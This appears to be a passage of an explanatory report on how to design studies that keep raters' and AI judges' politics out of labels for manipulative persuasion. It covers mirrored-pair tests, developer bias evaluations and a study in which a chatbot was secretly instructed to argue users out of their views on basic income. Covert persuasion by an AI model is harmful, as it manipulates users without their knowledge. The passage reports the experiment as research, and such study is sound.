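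Breznau and Borjas warn that AI agents could help ideologically motivated researchers find a method that supports the conclusion they already hold. In persuasion research, the same could happen without an ideological motive. A team that sincerely believes one side's messages are more manipulative may assume an AI judge is faulty when its ratings don't match that belief, and keep adjusting the judge's instructions until they do.

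## Which study designs keep the judge's politics out of the label?

Choosing the messages, raters and analysis before seeing any results can make it harder for researchers to adjust a judge until its labels look right. Each available study design blocks one way politics can affect a label but leaves others open.

### Left and right raters on mirrored pairs

A simple test would often separate rater bias from real differences between messages. Researchers write, say, 100 mirrored pairs on many subjects and recruit equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing raters. They show each rater one message, chosen at random, because a rater who saw both halves of a pair might label them alike just to look fair. The rater decides whether the message is manipulative under a written definition. The researchers then calculate how often each group flagged each side's messages. These invented results show four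 patterns they might find.

| Left-wing raters flag left, right messages | Right-wing raters flag left, right messages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 50% | 50%, 30% | Both groups favour their own side |
| 30%, 50% | 30%, 50% | The right-wing messages are more manipulative, or both groups share a bias |
| 50%, 50% | 30%, 30% | Left-wing raters are stricter with everyone |
| 30%, 50% | 40%, 40% | Unclear |

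Some algebra shows why the last pattern is unclear. Let D be the real difference between the messages, meaning how much more often an unbiased rater would flag the right-wing ones. Let b₁ be the amount by which left-wing raters favour their own side, and b₂ the amount by which right-wing raters favour theirs. Then:

left-wing raters' gap = D + b₁

right-wing raters' gap = D − b₂

Subtracting one gap from the other gives b₁ + b₂, the total bias. In the last row the gaps are 20 points and 0, so the total bias is 20 points, but the results don't show which group it comes from. All of it could come from left-wing raters, with no real difference between the messages. Both groups could be biased by 10 points, with a real difference of 10. Or all of it could come from right-wing raters, with a real difference of 20 that they overlook. If neither group is biased against its own side, the real difference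 is between the two gaps.

Mirroring is meant to make D zero in advance, but it is hard to do well. Maria's and Danny's messages about Medicaid look alike, but hers blames the people behind a rule and includes a deadline, while his blames people who "could work and won't". If raters of both parties think it is worse to attack poor people than to attack officials, both groups will flag Danny's message more often without being biased. If only left-wing raters think so, the results will resemble the last row of the table. Those raters will seem to favour their own side, although they may be applying a principle they would also apply to a left-wing message.

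Researchers can avoid much of this problem by planting a cue. They write each message with and without an appeal to fear, then measure how much the appeal raises the share of raters who flag the message. The two versions of Danny's message are otherwise identical, so its other differences from Maria's have little effect on the comparison.

The test also needs many raters. With flag rates of around 40%, a study needs about 750 independent labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a total bias of 20 points, and about 12,000 to have the same chance of detecting a total bias of 5 points.

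### Hiding the party and the source

Removing names and parties from messages prevents raters from reacting to them, which matters because telling models to ignore party labels didn't work in the Austrian manifesto experiment. But hiding the source from every rater doesn't show how much it would have changed the labels. In a study of news reading, Gallup/Knight Foundation (2021) randomly assigned users to see or not see each item's news outlet. A labelling study could randomly assign raters in the same way and compare the two sets of labels.

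Hiding a message's source doesn't hide its conclusion, so any rater who reads "Keep the work rule" still knows which side the message is on. Hiding the source can also remove information that raters need. A message that begins "As a doctor" may come from a doctor or from someone faking expertise, and the text alone may not show which.

### Combining the labels or keeping them apart

If researchers give the average label from left-wing raters and the average label from right-wing raters equal weight, the measured gap between the two sides' messages is D + (b₁ − b₂)/2. The bias cancels out only if both groups are equally biased. Taking a majority vote when one side has more raters can increase the bias, as the Medicaid example showed.

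Researchers can instead report each group's labels separately, an approach called perspectivism. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) describes a weak and a strong form. The weak form may give some annotators more weight than others but still produces one label, which suits questions with a correct answer. The strong form keeps the full distribution of labels, which suits judgments such as whether a text is toxic.

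Sirotkina trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 US adults. It predicts how different groups will rate an image rather than giving it a single score. She then applied it to protest photographs from an earlier study, and it predicted that Republicans and conservatives would respond more favourably to those that the study's annotators had scored as more violent. The violence scores alone would not show that the parties probably react differently to those images.

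Judging whether a message is "manipulative" combines questions of fact and judgment. Raters may have to decide whether a clerk lost Maria's form, which is a matter of fact, and whether "they don't care" unfairly maligns a group, which is a judgment. Reporting labels separately by the raters' party would be informative for the judgment, but for the factual question it would present a mistake as a point of view. Researchers would do better to ask the two questions separately than to ask only whether the message is manipulative.

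A developer who still needs a single decision on each message could block it only when a left-wing and a right-wing rater both flag it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that raters flag the other side's message 60% of the time and their own side's 30% of the time. Both raters will then flag either message 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.3), so the political gap disappears. But if right-wing raters flag both messages 45% of the time while left-wing raters stay biased, Danny's message is blocked 27% of the time and Maria's 13.5%. The rule also gives each side a veto, so a manipulative message gets through whenever the rater from its own side doesn't flag it.

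### Narrower definitions and opposed teams

Under a definition based on process, raters don't have to decide which policy is better, but they still have to decide what counts as manipulation. Researchers can narrow that decision by asking about things a rater can point to in the text, such as whether it claims to know a group's motives. Both Medicaid messages make such a claim, so an honest rater has to mark both. Researchers still make a political choice when they decide which questions to ask.

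Researchers with opposed views can deal with that choice through what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration, in which they agree on a study's design before collecting any data. A conservative and a liberal could each write half the pairs, reject pairs that seemed badly matched, and state in advance which results would change their minds. They would catch assumptions that only one side holds, but not those they share. They might also agree most easily by dropping the most divisive topics, where bias is most likely.

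AI developers have taken a step in this direction by inviting outside reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the company was working with the Future of Free Speech, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project to review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. Outside review of a finished model gives critics less influence than a joint design would.

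### How Anthropic and OpenAI test their models

Developers already use a version of mirrored pairs to test models, with a model as the judge. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

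Two other measures were how often a model refused and how often its answers acknowledged the opposing view. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, and Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, at 46%.

The even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model treated better, so Llama 4's 66% means only that it often treated the two sides differently. The comparison between companies is also imperfect, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

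Since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was grading its own answers along with its competitors', Anthropic checked it against other models. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. Agreement is evidence of consistency more than of fairness. The two models applied the same written standard with different strictness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the gap between them was largest for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer was polite but hardly engaged with the request.

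Newer Claude models score slightly higher. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. By October, it was reporting 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find how many pairs the later run used or which model graded it.

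A model can score high and still lean left in ordinary answers. Claude Opus 4.8, released between those two sets of models, gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers to the Washington Post. The Post asked questions without taking a side, whereas many of Anthropic's prompts assign the model a side. A model could write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one party when the prompt does not specify a side.

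OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers unslanted questions as well. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
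- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

Among the older models, the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero, so small scores are hard to interpret.

Charged liberal prompts raised bias scores more than charged conservative ones did. That could mean the models are more willing to go along with liberals, but the prompts may not match. In the published example on immigration, the liberal prompt calls border policy racist and mentions dying children. The conservative one says the country is being invaded and asks why the army isn't used, but it makes no accusation comparable to racism. A model might respond differently to an accusation of racism whichever side made it.

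OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses showed signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If the share were similar for ChatGPT's responses, fewer than two in every thousand political responses would show signs of bias. That is far below the rates outsiders found with controversial questions, partly because everyday political requests are milder and partly because OpenAI uses its own model to determine what counts as a sign of bias.

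### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires nonpartisan models that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. If an agency ends a contract because a vendor won't comply, the vendor pays for removing the model.

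The order's ban on building in partisan judgments covers only intentional ones, so a model whose lean came from web text or annotators' preferences might satisfy it. The order also gives only left-wing examples of ideology, including "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias". Part of the dispute about those ideas is factual, so a model that reports evidence of racial discrimination could look truthful to one official and ideological to another. An order that listed only right-wing doctrines would create the same problem.

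The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lets vendors show neutrality largely through documents. The memo tells agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its evaluations, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies that want more assurance may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. The memo doesn't set a passing score or specify who should grade the answers. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules, and the memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

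Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. Since the vendor can choose the topics, pairs and judge, an official could accept a high score even if it doesn't show that Democrats and Republicans would both consider the answers fair.

### When one side is less accurate

The main objection to all these designs is that equal treatment is a misleading standard when one side's messages contain more falsehoods. In that case, a difference in labels isn't evidence of bias, but people who dislike the result can always blame the raters.

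Mosleh (2024) describes a *Nature* study that tested this defence in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. He and his colleagues sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden hashtag. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. To find out whether the groups had behaved differently beforehand, the researchers looked at which of 60 news sites they had linked to.

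Eight professional fact-checkers rated the sites' trustworthiness, and so did politically balanced groups of ordinary people. To calculate such a balanced rating, Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, separately averaged the ratings of people who preferred the Democrats and people who preferred the Republicans. They then averaged the two results, so each party counted equally however many raters it had.

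With either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites, so bias among left-wing fact-checkers can't easily explain the difference. Seven other datasets, together covering 16 countries, showed similar associations between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

Some slant would remain in the balanced ratings if Democrats marked down right-wing sites more harshly than Republicans marked down left-wing ones. People in both parties might also distrust sites they had never heard of, which would lower the ratings of whichever side relied more on small outlets. That is less likely with the fact-checkers, who presumably knew the sites better. The ratings covered whole sites rather than the articles people shared. The users weren't representative of Americans, and Mosleh and his colleagues don't rule out bias in Twitter's decisions. They add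 that their reasoning would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at individual posts instead. On X, volunteers can write a note explaining why a post is misleading. X publishes the note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, which is similar to requiring a flag from both a left-wing and a right-wing rater. Of 19,569 published notes, 69.8% were on Republicans' posts, 2.3 times as many as on Democrats' posts. Democrats posted more in a random sample, so the gap doesn't come from Republicans posting more.

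The number of notes that passed was 2.3 times as high for Republicans' posts as for Democrats', and two differences produced that ratio. Volunteers proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, which could partly reflect who volunteers, and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to pass (10.4% against 6.8%). The pass rate is not a pure measure of accuracy, because Republican volunteers may have written many weak notes about prominent Democrats. Only 13 of 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts passed. But weak notes that failed don't change the number that passed, so they can't explain why that number was more than twice as high for Republicans' posts.

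These studies concern misinformation, so they don't show that right-wing persuasion is more manipulative, but they do show that equal flag rates are the wrong target for a sample of real messages. Mirrored pairs are balanced by design and can test the judge, but they can't show how often each side manipulates people in practice. Researchers need a representative sample to measure that. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* makes this point about news and tests people on 80 items drawn at random from over 775,000. On that sample, liberals were better at telling true news from false but more inclined to believe news that suited their politics, though neither difference was drastic.

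A persuasion study could use both mirrored pairs and real messages. If raters from both parties flagged both versions in the mirrored pairs equally often, but flagged 20% of one side's real messages and 10% of the other's, the difference would probably come from the messages.

### Measuring opinion change without labels

Researchers can also avoid labels by controlling how a chatbot persuades and measuring the effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, did this with universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They had 3,160 participants from California, Florida and South Dakota use a chatbot they built. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' view of basic income whenever a conversation offered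 a natural opening. The rest kept the unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The researchers had written the instructions, so no rater had to decide which conversations were covert. Persuasion in either direction counted the same, as in the Google DeepMind study, so nobody had to judge whether basic income is a good idea.

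Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one could be due to chance. Covertness alone doesn't explain the difference. Four in ten participants in the covert group never encountered the topic. When covert conversations did mention it, the sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversations. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards.

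Testing both directions exposed an imbalance. The chatbot raised basic income in an average of 3.0 conversations when instructed to argue for it, but in only 1.8 when instructed to argue against it, and its arguments against often began by conceding the policy's benefits. Covert persuasion moved opponents more than supporters (0.057 versus 0.022 standard deviations), while the open conversation moved supporters more (0.42 versus 0.22). The underlying models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, may lean towards basic income, or everyday conversations about money may offer more openings to recommend it than to criticise it. A study that tested only one direction would have missed the imbalance and could have mistaken its effect for a difference between left-wing and right-wing users.

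Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did (by 0.12 standard deviations) and were a little less willing to keep using it. Neither those ratings nor the change in opinion shows whether the covert persuasion was harmful.
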